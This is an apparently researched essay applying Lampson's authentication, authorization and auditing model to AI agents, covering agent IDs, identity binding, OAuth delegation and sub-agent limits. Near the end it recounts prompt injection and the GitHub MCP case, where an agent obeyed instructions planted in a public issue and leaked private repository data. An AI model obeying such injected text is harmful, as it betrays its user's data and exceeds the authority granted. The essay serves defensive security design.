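# Butler Lampson's gold standard of authentication, authorization and auditing, applied to AI agents

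## What Lampson meant by the gold standard

Authentication, authorization and auditing are three basic mechanisms of computer security. Authentication establishes who made a request, authorization determines what that party may do, and auditing keeps a record that people can later use to work out what happened and why. The computer scientist Butler Lampson called them the gold standard for security, a pun on the fact that all three words begin with Au, the chemical symbol for gold. Engineers and standards bodies now apply much the same division to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as calling tools or buying goods, with limited supervision.

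Lampson won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He was publishing on protection in computer systems by 1974, and he worked at Digital Equipment Corporation in 1990 and at Microsoft by 2000.

In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), Lampson ties the mechanisms to plain questions. Authentication answers "Who said that?" or, when the concern is a leak, who is getting the information. Authorization answers who the system trusts to do which operations on a given object. Auditing covers the decisions based on those answers. Lampson calls the "who" in these questions a principal, which can be anything capable of making a request or a statement, such as a person, a group, a machine, a program or an encryption key.

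### The access control model

The three mechanisms fit into a model of access control that was already standard when Lampson wrote. Suppose a clerk's program sends a request to overwrite a payroll file. The program is the principal, the file is the object, and a guard, which security engineers also call a reference monitor, stands between them. The guard uses authentication information to identify the source of the request, and authorization information that lists who may do what to the file. If the list permits the operation for this principal, the guard passes the request to the object, which carries it out. In Lampson's diagram, the guard also records its decision in an audit log.

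Lampson uses a separate guard, rather than having the file system check permissions itself, because a small component that only makes access decisions is easier to get right. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, discusses the drawback more openly. The guard must generally base its decision on the principal, the operation and perhaps the operation's parameters. Even a modest rule, such as enforcing disk quotas only for novice users, does not fit this model. The designer has to build two write operations, one with quotas and one without, and deny novices the second, or else have the file system call a separate quota object. The guard's decision also does not take into account why the principal made the request.

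A system with a working guard is still insecure if its objects are badly built. For example, a file's "read" operation might alter the data, or its "write" operation might affect other files.

### Policy, mechanism and assurance

Lampson divides the study of a secure system into policy, mechanism and assurance. Policy is what the system is supposed to do, mechanism is how it does it, and assurance is whether it really works. Elsewhere in computing these are called specification, implementation and correctness. The gold standard belongs under mechanism, so someone has to supply a policy before it can enforce one.

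A typical policy might be that only authorized employees may see confidential information. This has a positive half, that those employees get access, and a negative half, that nobody else does. People talk mostly about the negative half, but in practice the positive half gets more attention, because an employee who cannot open a file complains the same day, while excess access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. Permissions therefore tend to become too broad, and nothing in the daily running of the system corrects them.

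Assurance depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, software and settings that a system's security relies on. What the base includes varies with the security policy. If the policy for an office network is that its machines may browse the web but use no other internet service, the base is just the firewall. If the policy also forbids running downloaded software, the base includes the browser code and settings that enforce this. On a Unix machine where users may read system directories but write only to their own, the base includes the hardware, the core of the operating system, every program that can write to a system directory, the password file and the directory permissions. A smaller base is better because there is less to get wrong. Ordinary use is a poor test of the base because it puts the system into very few of its possible states, while attackers deliberately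 steer it into the others.

Much of Lampson's argument depends on his inclusion of settings. Programmers write code once, but every installation has its own accounts, passwords, group lists and permissions, usually set up by less skilled people relying on poor documentation. He expects the settings to be wrong most of the time and cites studies that found this. One of his examples is a large company where more than half of the database servers had a blank administrator password, though his source is a personal communication. He proposes giving users about three levels to choose from (me, my group or company, the world) and having software translate that choice into the hundreds of detailed settings.

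### Value, locks and punishment

Most of the paper's first pages are about economics. Lampson starts from a puzzle: locks on houses are easy to defeat and credit cards easy to forge, yet people live with both. His explanation is that security in the physical world rests on value, locks and punishment, and that punishment does most of the work. An offender weighs the gain from a crime against the cost of the punishment multiplied by the probability of suffering it. In symbols, if the gain is G, the cost of punishment C and the probability p, the crime is unattractive when

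p × C > G.

To use illustrative figures, a burglar who expects to make $1,000 from a break-in, and for whom a conviction would be as bad as losing $50,000, should stay at home once the chance of conviction passes 2%. On this view, a lock has to make breaking in hard enough to deter casual intruders, but it does not have to stop a determined burglar.

The potential victim makes a similar calculation. Protection isn't worth buying if it costs more than the expected loss, which is the cost of recovering from a break-in times its probability. Banks can build safe deposit boxes that resist determined attack, but people keep few things in them because they are expensive and inconvenient. The victim's probability of loss is low largely because the offender's risk of punishment is high, so without police the victim would have reason to spend more on locks. Lampson sees this in national security,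 where no police or courts can punish the attacker and mistakes in defense matter much more. He thinks people wrongly came to expect perfect computer security because military needs dominated early research and cryptography is nearly perfect.

For everyone else, he concludes that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention. This assumes that attackers can estimate the odds of being caught and care about the penalty.

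Lampson uses the same reasoning to explain why computers are so insecure. Buyers prefer features to security. Security delays products, takes time to set up and gets in the way of work, and the danger looks small. He writes that the only really successful security products were firewalls and antivirus programs, whose makers designed them to need no user setup and to interfere very little.

Lampson concedes that nobody has accurate data on what security failures cost, and infers from customers' reluctance to pay for security that bad security is not costing them much. But customers can act only on the losses they know about. Lampson notes that an undetected attack is much more dangerous than an obvious one, because the attacker can repeat it and the victim does not know to recover. An infected machine also harms other people's machines, which its owner has little reason to consider. Customers'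 reluctance to pay is therefore fairly good evidence that they thought security was not worth the price, but weaker evidence that they were right.

### Alice, Intel and Microsoft

The second half of the paper covers a harder case, in which the requester and the guard belong to different organizations and no central authority manages both. In Lampson's example, Alice, an Intel employee, belongs to Atom, a joint Intel–Microsoft project. She logs in with a smart card and opens Spectra, a project web page on a Microsoft server. Lampson uses the example to explain why the server should let her in.

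His tool is a relation between principals that he calls "speaks for". If P speaks for Q about some set of statements, then whatever P says within that set counts as said by Q too. Q takes responsibility for it. Alice's access depends on a chain of such relations, each arrow meaning "speaks for":

session key ⇒ temporary key ⇒ Alice's key ⇒ Alice@Intel ⇒ Atom@Microsoft ⇒ Spectra (reads and writes only)

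The request arrives over an encrypted connection protected by a session key. This alone shows only that the request came from whoever holds that key at the other end. Alice's login system ties the session to a temporary key by using that key to sign its reply to a challenge from the server. (Making a digital signature takes a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.) The temporary key gets its authority from the smart card, which has signed a certificate for it with Alice's long-term key, so the card doesn't have to authenticate her to Microsoft again.

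So far the server has dealt only with keys, which mean nothing to people. Intel supplies a name by certifying that the long-term key belongs to Alice@Intel. Microsoft's group database lists Alice@Intel as a member of Atom. The last link is the access control list, which is attached to a resource and sets out who may do what to it. Spectra's list gives Atom read and write access. Any other kind of request fails at this link, because Atom speaks for Spectra only about reads and writes.

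The server also needs a reason to believe each link. Lampson's rule for every link is to believe that P speaks for Q if Q says so, because a responsible adult, "or the computer equivalent", may delegate its own authority. So a signature made with Alice's key establishes that the temporary key speaks for Alice's key. Names cannot sign, so Lampson adds a convention that a name's parent may delegate on its behalf. Intel vouches for Alice@Intel, and Microsoft vouches for membership of Atom@Microsoft.

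In the example, a Microsoft server recognizes Intel's signature because the two companies have a direct relationship, and Microsoft has put Intel's public key in a company-wide directory that all its servers trust for outside names. The alternative is to go up the hierarchy of internet names, as browsers did when they relied on the certificate company Verisign to confirm the name of any website. This is convenient but puts a great deal of trust in one party. Limits on who may vouch for which names also matter. Lampson points out that if every part of a network could assign any identity to anyone, a distant subsidiary of Microsoft could authenticate a stranger as Bill Gates.

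"Speaks for" connects authentication to authorization because both consist of links of the same form. The links from the session key to Alice@Intel establish who is asking, and the entry on Spectra's list establishes what Atom may do. Group membership could be classed as either. Lampson counts it as authentication information, but the guard applies the same reasoning either way. It checks for an unbroken chain from the request to the resource and denies the request if it finds none. The same notation can also represent a running program as a principal, and the completed chain is recorded in the audit log.

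### How the phrase developed

Lampson described the three mechanisms before he called them the gold standard. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) is a draft of chapters for *Computers at Risk*, a report on computer security that the National Academy Press published in 1991. A table in the draft lists the management controls of businessmen and accountants beside the "security services" of technologists, as much the same thing under different names. Individual accountability corresponds to authentication, and auditing has the same name in both columns. Separation of duty, the accountants' rule that two different people must approve an important transaction, falls under the broader heading of authorization.

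The table has a fourth row, recovery, which covers finding out what damage was done and who did it, restoring the resources and punishing the offenders. Lampson had not yet written the draft's section on recovery, which contains only the placeholder "Need words here."

The similarity to accounting helps explain why Lampson ranks auditing equally with authentication and authorization. Accountants assume that some insiders will cheat, and they set up the books so that the cheating shows. The 1990 draft likewise says that insiders can compromise every computer system, which makes accountability "a vital last resort".

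Lampson's 2004 paper refers readers to *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, which he and colleagues published in 1992, for the details of chains of trust. The 1992 paper uses "handoff" for what he calls delegation in 2004, and it reserves "delegate" for something narrower.

Lampson had used the phrase in print by 2000, when he wrote that the three mechanisms form the gold standard for security. He did not explain the choice of words, and a reader could take it as ordinary praise. The parenthesis about Au first appears in the 2004 revision. The revision's other changes are small but consistently give more weight to the damage attacks do. In 2000 Lampson wrote that attacks were not doing much harm, and in 2004 he described the harm as "limited, though growing". The 2000 version listed four defensive strategies: isolating a system, excluding attackers, restricting what they can do once inside,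 and punishing them. The revision added a fifth, recovering from the damage, which was the subject of the section he had left unwritten in the 1990 draft.

### The division reaches AI agents

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft concept paper for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list questions about identification, authentication, authorization and auditing. They ask what information is essential to an agent's identity, and whether that identity should last or expire with the task. On authentication, they ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how an organization should issue and revoke the agent's keys. On authorization, they ask how to limit an agent to the least access it needs when its actions are hard to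 predict at deployment. On auditing, they ask how to make logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorization.

Booth and colleagues do not mention Lampson. They present identification, authentication and authorization as foundational principles of identity management, and they propose building on existing standards such as OAuth, which issues tokens that let one program use another service within set limits. Identifying agents was also a recurring theme at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) observes that authentication, authorization, delegation and accountability had occupied that community for decades. This common practice best explains why NIST's principles resemble Lampson's trio.

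The fit is close but not exact. Booth and colleagues ask how agents might log their intent as well as their actions, whereas Lampson's log holds the decisions of the guard, which has no information about intent. They pair auditing with non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot later deny having made a statement. Lampson put this under authentication in 1990. They also give a separate heading to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows the text as if it were an instruction. An injected agent can have a genuine identity and valid permissions, so a guard that checks only those will allow its requests.

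The paper drew over 600 formal submissions, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a November conference session. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* draws on these comments and describes early agent deployments as repeating a familiar pattern of putting features and immediate value before security. Lampson described the software market in the same way 22 years earlier. NIST also advises, much as Lampson did, that the secure path will have to be the easy one for consumers, or they will keep giving agents their own passwords. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

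The demonstration is still "planned", according to Galluzzo's notice, and the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (NCCoE is NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The center has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. Booth and colleagues limit the first effort to agents inside enterprises, where an organization can control both the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The equivalent in Lampson's example would be a visitor to Spectra from a company that has no relationship with Microsoft and whose key nobody has put in the directory.

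## Authentication: identifying an AI agent and who answers for it

In Lampson's example, the answer to "Who said that?" is simply Alice. When an AI agent makes the request, a full answer identifies the software, the instance of it that is running, and the person or company responsible for what it does. An instance is one running copy, with its own user, history, memory and tools. A hotel that takes a booking from an agent might want all three. Knowing the software helps the hotel judge whether the agent is reliable, knowing the instance lets it connect an odd request with an earlier one, and it needs a person or company to bill.

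Knowing one of these facts does not reveal the others. Thousands of people may run the same software, one person may run dozens of instances, and an attacker can take over an instance without changing its software or registered owner.

### Which software is running

A program file cannot make requests until a machine, which Lampson calls the host, loads it. In his example, authenticating Microsoft's database program SQL Server takes four steps.

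1. The host computes a hash of the program file. This is a short string, and any change to the file produces a different one.
2. Microsoft signs a statement that this hash belongs to the name Microsoft/SQLServer, because a hash means as little to people as a key does.
3. The host makes a pair of keys, gives the private one to the running program, and vouches that the public one speaks for SQL Server.
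4. A third party confirms that the host may vouch for SQL Server. Without this, nobody has a reason to believe step 3.

The result is another chain of "speaks for" links:

program's key ⇒ running program ⇒ hash ⇒ SQLServer

The fourth step is important because whoever controls the host can interfere with anything it runs. Lampson describes a Microsoft design, NGSCB, that moved this trust into hardware. The PC stored a private key in a protected place and used it to certify a small, separate operating system, which then certified its own applications.

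The procedure works on an AI agent's program too, but the hash covers less of what determines its behavior. Lampson stressed that even a database server depends on its settings. An agent also depends on its instructions, its memory and the tools it can call. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, therefore separates the trained model from the configured agent, and both from the workload, the process running on a particular machine. A hash of the model's weights identifies the model, but it is the same for every deployment of those weights, and anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can deploy them again. Short-lived workload certificates are a mature technology for proving which process is at the other end of a connection, but *AI Identity* notes that such a certificate "authenticates the container and not the content".

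A host could also hash the instructions, tools and memory, but then the hash would change whenever the agent saved something to memory, and someone would have to approve the new one. If the hash leaves memory out, the agent can change a great deal under the same identity. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give the example of a coding agent that a user allows to diagnose a failed test. The agent later saves untrusted tool output as a reusable rule, which shapes what it does from then on. They also point out that the stakes can change while the model, the program around it and the list of tools stay bit-for-bit identical, as when the agent moves from editing code to publishing it.

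An unchanged hash is useful evidence that nobody has swapped the agent's software, but weak evidence of how the agent will behave, because a language model can give different responses to the same input.

### Which instance it is

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving each instance of an AI system its own ID. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance and incident history. The ID contains a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which could include the developer's description of the system, earlier incidents, the instructions the instance is running under, or the other instances it has created.

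Existing identifiers don't establish both which AI agent acted and who answers for it. A user account separates one user's activity from another's, but it doesn't separate the agents that one user runs. A request can include the name of an AI system, but an attacker can include the same name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, explain why OAuth login tokens are also inadequate. Each token works at one service, so if an agent misuses an airline's site and then a hotel's, investigators can't tell from the two tokens that the same agent was behind both. The token also doesn't connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it, and it doesn't apply when two agents deal with each other directly. Internet addresses don't reliably identify an agent either, because they change and several users can share one.

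The link between an instance and its sub-agents matters most when someone splits up a harmful task. In an example from the 2024 paper, a user tells one instance to run a personalized influence campaign, and it creates many others that each work on a single target. Each conversation may look minor on its own. If every descendant's ID refers back to the original instance, an investigator can find the whole campaign.

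How long an ID should last is less clear. In the 2024 paper, an instance is roughly one chat session, and regenerating a single answer creates a new instance. The 2025 paper compares instances to the numbered processes in an operating system, each with its own interaction history, tools and memory. A record of past incidents is of little use if the ID lasts only an hour, but a lasting ID makes it easier to track the agent, and perhaps its user, across the internet.

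The recipient also has to know that the ID is genuine. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks in the 2024 paper. Someone could alter the ID in transit, forge one in another author's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encrypted connections already deal with alteration, and digital signatures deal with forgery. They suggest countering the misuse of a genuine ID with methods that tie provenance records to a piece of content, which in this case is the agent's output. Lampson's third step has the same purpose. An instance that holds a private key can sign what it sends, and an impostor can produce the same signature only if they have copied the key as well as the ID.

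### Who answers for it

AI agents have no legal standing of their own, so an ID for an instance does not give an injured party anyone to pursue. Chan and colleagues (2025) call the missing part identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. The person or company linked to the agent need not be the only one responsible, since an employee may run the agent, a manager may review its work and a company may employ them both.

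The 2025 paper adds certification, in which a developer, user or outside auditor makes a checkable claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has or how it handles sensitive data. The agent ID identifies the instance and can include these certificates and a link to whoever answers for it. A bank could then ask for an ID with a verified owner and a current certificate before letting an agent move money.

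Binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. Agents would make such schemes cheaper to run. If each account had to be traceable to a verified person, the schemer would need many verified people.

### A design that ties all three together

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that links an agent's user, code and execution. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. The agent's ID combines a cryptographic commitment to its program, a hash of its security settings, the user's ID and a readable name. The user registers it on a blockchain, where anyone can look it up.

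When the agent starts, it has to prove that its owner is present. The device photographs the user's face and turns the image into a vector of 128 numbers. It then compares this with the vector stored at registration:

(v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖) ≥ τ

The left side measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is the lowest score that counts as a match. The proof shows that the score reached τ without revealing either vector. A second proof shows that the local settings match the hash on the blockchain. The agent then produces a proof for each turn of its work, showing that the registered program ran and that outside data, such as a reply from a language model, came from the named server. Each proof also checks the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a turn.

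Almost all the computing time is spent on the agent's side. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the face proof took 15 seconds, the settings proof 31 seconds, and each of three turns 38 to 40 seconds. The total was about two minutes and 42 seconds, for programs that each ran in less than 20 milliseconds. Checking a proof took between 14 and 93 milliseconds. Proofs grew by about 250 kilobytes per turn, so at the same rates a task of 100 turns would need more than an hour of proving and a proof of about 25 megabytes. Registering a user used about 390,000 gas, the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation, and registering an agent used about 508,000, compared with 21,000 for a plain transfer of money.

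In return, the other party no longer has to trust the host's claim about which program ran, which was the weak point in Lampson's procedure. It must still trust the device's camera, because the formula shows only that two vectors match, not that one of them came from a live face. The proof about a model's reply identifies the server that sent the reply, not the model.

Lin and colleagues say that binding the agent to its owner prevents "command injection attacks". The face check can keep a stranger from operating the agent, but it cannot stop prompt injection through a web page. Every proof would still be valid during such an attack, because the page really did come from that server and the registered program really did process it.

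### Registration, ownership and retirement

Someone also has to create these identities, keep them up to date and cancel them. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, makes this a fourth fundamental, "Administer", alongside authentication, authorization and auditing. (Kalyanasundaram works at WSO2, which sells identity software.) It has five stages:

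- At registration, the agent gets a unique identifier, a description and a named person or team who is liable for it.
- At configuration, it gets credentials and the narrowest permissions that will do.
- In operation, administrators monitor it and replace its keys periodically.
- Under governance, they check that it still needs its access and still has an owner.
- At retirement, they revoke its credentials and those of any sub-agents that depend on it.

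Kalyanasundaram holds that every agent must have a unique identity and a liable owner. Common practice breaks both rules. The easiest way to deploy an agent is to run it inside a user's login session, where it inherits all of the user's permissions and nobody reading the logs can tell its actions from the user's. The usual alternative is a service account, which is designed for stable connections between machines and typically has no designated owner or expiry date. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities and another 45.6% run them on shared keys.

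Lampson would have counted most of this administration as settings. It deserves its own heading because authentication cannot detect administrative failures. For example, if an employee leaves and nobody retires the agent they set up, the agent's key still passes every check.

### Objections to agent IDs

The main objections appear in the proposals themselves. Binding agents to people requires collecting information about those people, and Chan and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that reduced anonymity can endanger personal safety, deter whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. An attacker may steal an ID or compromise the authority that issues it. IDs can also help attackers choose targets. If logs of agents' activity leak, attackers can see which agents handle valuable business and which websites they visit, then plant prompt injections on those sites.

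A certificate can be uninformative, or even a sign that its holder is less trustworthy. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but often did no checking. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman which found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A seal that is easy to get is most useful to sites that people have reason to distrust, and the same could be true of certificates for agents.

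Partly because of these risks, the 2024 paper recommends only limited experimentation with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact real people. Services could slow down instances that have no ID but should still let them in. This protects anonymous use but reduces coverage, because people who plan to misuse an agent are the least likely to give it an ID. Making IDs compulsory is also difficult, because ordinary programs don't have them and a service that deals with both would need some way to recognize an agent posing as an ordinary program.

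One reply to the privacy objection is that an identity can be bound to an agent without being made public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when needed, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

### China's split-knowledge design

China has taken this approach nationally. In June 2026 it released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and call outside tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported that the aims were to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents.

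The following month, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described a national identity layer that hides an agent's owner from every business the agent deals with. The first author heads a company that helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The coauthors work for state bodies, including two that run it. The paper gives the third quarter of 2026 as the planned launch date and contains no usage figures.

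A person enrolls by passing a face check run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then sends a reference number, without a name, to the State Information Center, the government body in charge of the agent registry. Other services would receive a different number for the same person. The person then registers a public key for each agent, and the Center issues a credential confirming that a verified person is responsible for that key.

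The ministry can therefore match the reference number to a name but has no record of the agent, while the Center can match the number to the agent but has no name. He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. A service that wants accountability asks the agent for fresh proof of its credential on every call, and keeps the proof. To trace a harmful call, a legal authority compels the Center to hand over the reference number and then the ministry to match it to a name.

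This works well against businesses and thieves. A shop never receives the person's name, so it cannot sell or leak it, and someone who breaks into one of the two databases gets only half of the link. Some exposure remains because each agent uses one public identifier everywhere. Services can pool their records of that identifier, and if the agent books one household's appointments, the pooled records will soon reveal the household.

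The design offers much less protection against the state, as He and colleagues concede. Both bodies belong to the same government, and only law and procedure stop officials from combining the two halves improperly. The system does not notify the person it identifies. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently join the logs into a record of the whole trace. The researchers acknowledge that a cryptographic scheme in which several key-holders must cooperate to recover a name would resist abuse better, but would have required re-engineering the ministry's existing identity service. Linking an agent is voluntary under present law, though the pressure to do so grows as more services require the credential.

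A trace can also end at the wrong person. An organizer can pay or coerce someone to pass the face check, and because the check happens once per person, that stand-in can register any number of agents. Sub-agents that connect through their parent's software share its key, so a trace can identify only the group, not the member that acted. The credential ties a person to a key without identifying the program that uses it. A customer defrauded by an agent can find out who owns it only by triggering a legal investigation.

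He and his colleagues conclude that holding identities in this way is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authority that does the tracing. They decline to say whether China's courts do so.

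## Authorization: what an agent may do on someone's behalf

Even when a service knows which agent is making a request and who is responsible for that agent, it still has to decide what the agent may do. A traveler who sends an agent to book a flight hasn't agreed to let it empty her bank account, and the airline needs some evidence of what she did agree to.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes to supply that evidence by extending OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. In the paper's example of ordinary OAuth, a calendar service reads a user's itinerary from an airline, using a token rather than the user's password, and keeps its access while the user is offline. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with a token that contains information about the user.

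### Three tokens

The proposal adds the agent to this arrangement in four steps.

1. Alice logs in to an OpenID provider, such as Google, which issues a signed ID token describing her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does so automatically. The agent gets an ID token of its own, which carries its agent ID.
3. Alice signs a delegation token, which is the new part. It refers to both ID tokens, for example by including a hash of each, and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has revoked it.
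4. The agent presents its credentials to a service. The service checks Alice's signature, confirms that both ID tokens are valid, and checks that the delegation is still in force and covers the request.

The references in the delegation token tie the permission to one person and one agent, so another agent cannot use it under its own ID. The service must trust the provider. Alice must trust the provider too, because it can see which services her agent visits.

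### Alice's flight in Lampson's notation

The delegation token is a "speaks for" statement with a limit attached, like Atom's for reads and writes. Another of Lampson's examples covers purchase orders under $5,000. Suppose Alice lets her agent buy flights under $500, and it finds one to Denver for $420. The airline's guard reasons as follows:

Alice says: agent ⇒ Alice (flights under $500 only)

agent says: buy the $420 flight

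therefore, Alice says: buy the $420 flight

A request for a $620 flight fails, but ten requests for $499 flights all succeed, because the limit applies to each purchase, not to the total.

The third line is what the guard would have concluded if Alice had bought the ticket herself. An audit log that kept the whole chain would show the difference, but the access decision depends only on the conclusion. So the airline cannot treat the two cases differently, for instance by asking for confirmation when an agent buys a nonrefundable ticket.

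Lampson's compound principals, which combine two principals into one, avoid this. For example, a program that Alice wants to run but doesn't trust can run as "Alice or FlakyProgram". The guard can't tell which of the two made a request, so it grants the request only if both are allowed access. Suppose Alice can open 12 folders, and FlakyProgram is on the access lists of five, three of which are among Alice's 12. Running as "Alice or FlakyProgram", the program can open only those three, whereas it could open all 12 if it simply spoke for Alice. Windows implements this idea as a "restricted token".

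A 1991 version of *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, uses a second compound, "B for A", which names both B and the party B is acting for. This is the narrower meaning of "delegate" that Lampson later dropped. A must sign a statement delegating to B, and B must explicitly accept. The airline could then give "agent for Alice" its own permissions on the access list. Lampson and colleagues suggest that a delegation should last about 30 minutes before B has to ask A to renew it. That limit suits a person at a workstation better than an agent that works overnight.

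### Impersonation, delegation and sub-agents

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) makes the same distinction. It defines how a program can trade one token for another, for either impersonation or delegation. As the software vendor Descope explains, a program that submits only the user's token gets impersonation, because the request contains no second identity. For delegation, the program also submits a token for the agent, and the server can then issue a token that names both the user and the agent. Impersonation corresponds to plain "speaks for", and delegation to "agent for Alice".

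Agents still commonly impersonate users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing impersonation with tokens that have separate fields for the user and the agent. The standards do not yet make this easy across organizations. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the agent across different kinds of token.

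When an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's requests must, in Lampson's notation, fall within the limit on every link in the chain. Suppose Alice's agent speaks for her only up to $500. If it declares that a sub-agent speaks for it about flights under $2,000, the sub-agent still cannot buy a $900 ticket in Alice's name.

Real tokens have to reproduce this property, and South describes two ways to do so. An agent can ask a central server to exchange its token for a narrower one, which makes revocation simpler but adds a delay at each step. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets any holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The second method works across loosely connected networks, but if Alice cancels her agent's permission, she cannot immediately cancel the tokens it has already passed on. South suggests limiting how many times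 each token can be used, to limit the damage if revocation comes late.

Limiting what each token permits does not protect a limit that several agents share. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. An agent can also buy twice by repeating an order after a timeout, not knowing that the first order went through. Preventing these duplicates requires a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before spending it.

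Restrictions can also be lost when permission passes from one system to another. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to one recipient. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that grants permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential properly but receives no information about the approved recipient or content. A valid credential is evidence that someone granted permission, but the service may not have the conditions attached to it.

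### Why the limits are not written in English

South and colleagues object to relying on instructions to enforce limits on an agent, because phrases such as "sensitive data" or "private emails" mean different things in different contexts, and because a prompt injection can override an instruction. They accept that telling an agent what not to do is convenient and can express conditions that formal rules handle badly.

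South and colleagues separate tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from resources, such as files, databases and websites. They put the firm limits on resources, because resources can be listed and ordinary software can enforce a rule that a certain folder is read-only without interpreting anyone's intentions. They treat instructions about the task as guidance, because tasks are open-ended and hard to describe in formal rules. If an attacker tricks the model, the model still can't open a folder that the rules block.

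Formal rules grow long, they differ from system to system, and few users can write them. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate a user's request into rules, which the user then checks. For example, a user might ask for access to the "projectAlpha" directories but not to any financial folders, and the model would write rules that explicitly deny access to a folder called "financials2023". South and colleagues did not test how reliable the translation is, and they acknowledge that users may overlook errors and that an injection could influence the rules themselves. Still, the user can inspect a proposed rule before it takes effect, and it will then apply the same way every time.

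A system's trusted computing base, in Lampson's terms, is everything its security depends on. If the model decides whether its own requests are permissible, the base includes the model and every text that might mislead it. A guard outside the model can take the model out of the base, but only for policies the guard can check. For example, a guard can stop the agent from spending over $500 on a flight, whatever the model does. But no guard can check whether the agent is buying the flight Alice would want, so that policy still depends on the model.

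### Prompt injection and the GitHub case

The second of the three main kinds of vulnerability Lampson listed was careless or hostile parties "giving bad instructions to good but gullible programs", and he noted that the instructions could pass through several such programs. Prompt injection fits this description closely. He advised that any program exposed to such instructions should be prudent or even paranoid, which is difficult for a language model meant to act on text.

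GitHub, a code-hosting site, provides a connector that lets AI agents work with a user's repositories, or project folders, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes how an attacker could post a malicious issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, in a user's public repository. In the researchers' test, the user's agent read the issue, followed its instructions and leaked data from private repositories it was authorized to access.

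According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private data because it was working through the user's account. The attack used no stolen password and no bug in the connector. Authentication correctly identified the account, and authorization correctly allowed it to read the private repository and write to the public one.

The agent in this case had too much access. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) advises users to limit an agent to the repositories it needs. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out that GitHub already offered tokens for a single repository. With one of these, the injected agent would have had nothing private to leak. Limiting access this way applies the "Alice or FlakyProgram" idea, but it doesn't help a user whose task requires both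 a private repository and a public one.

For that user, the danger comes from the combination of permissions. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a blog post about the demonstration, Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. A guard that examines one request at a time would allow the read and then the write, because each is permitted.

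Lampson mentions another model that fits this problem better, in which the guard decides whether information may flow to a principal. Such a guard could let the agent read the private repository but stop it from publicly posting what it found. Zhou and Zhang review several systems of this kind for AI agents. One of them, Fides, attaches confidentiality labels to data and tracks them as the agent works. Someone still has to decide when disclosure is legitimate, such as when a developer wants the agent to write public release notes from private code.

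GitHub (2025) later added a narrower check, which inspects agents' calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks a common way of stealing credentials, but it doesn't catch private text that contains no credentials.

### Testing a guard outside the model

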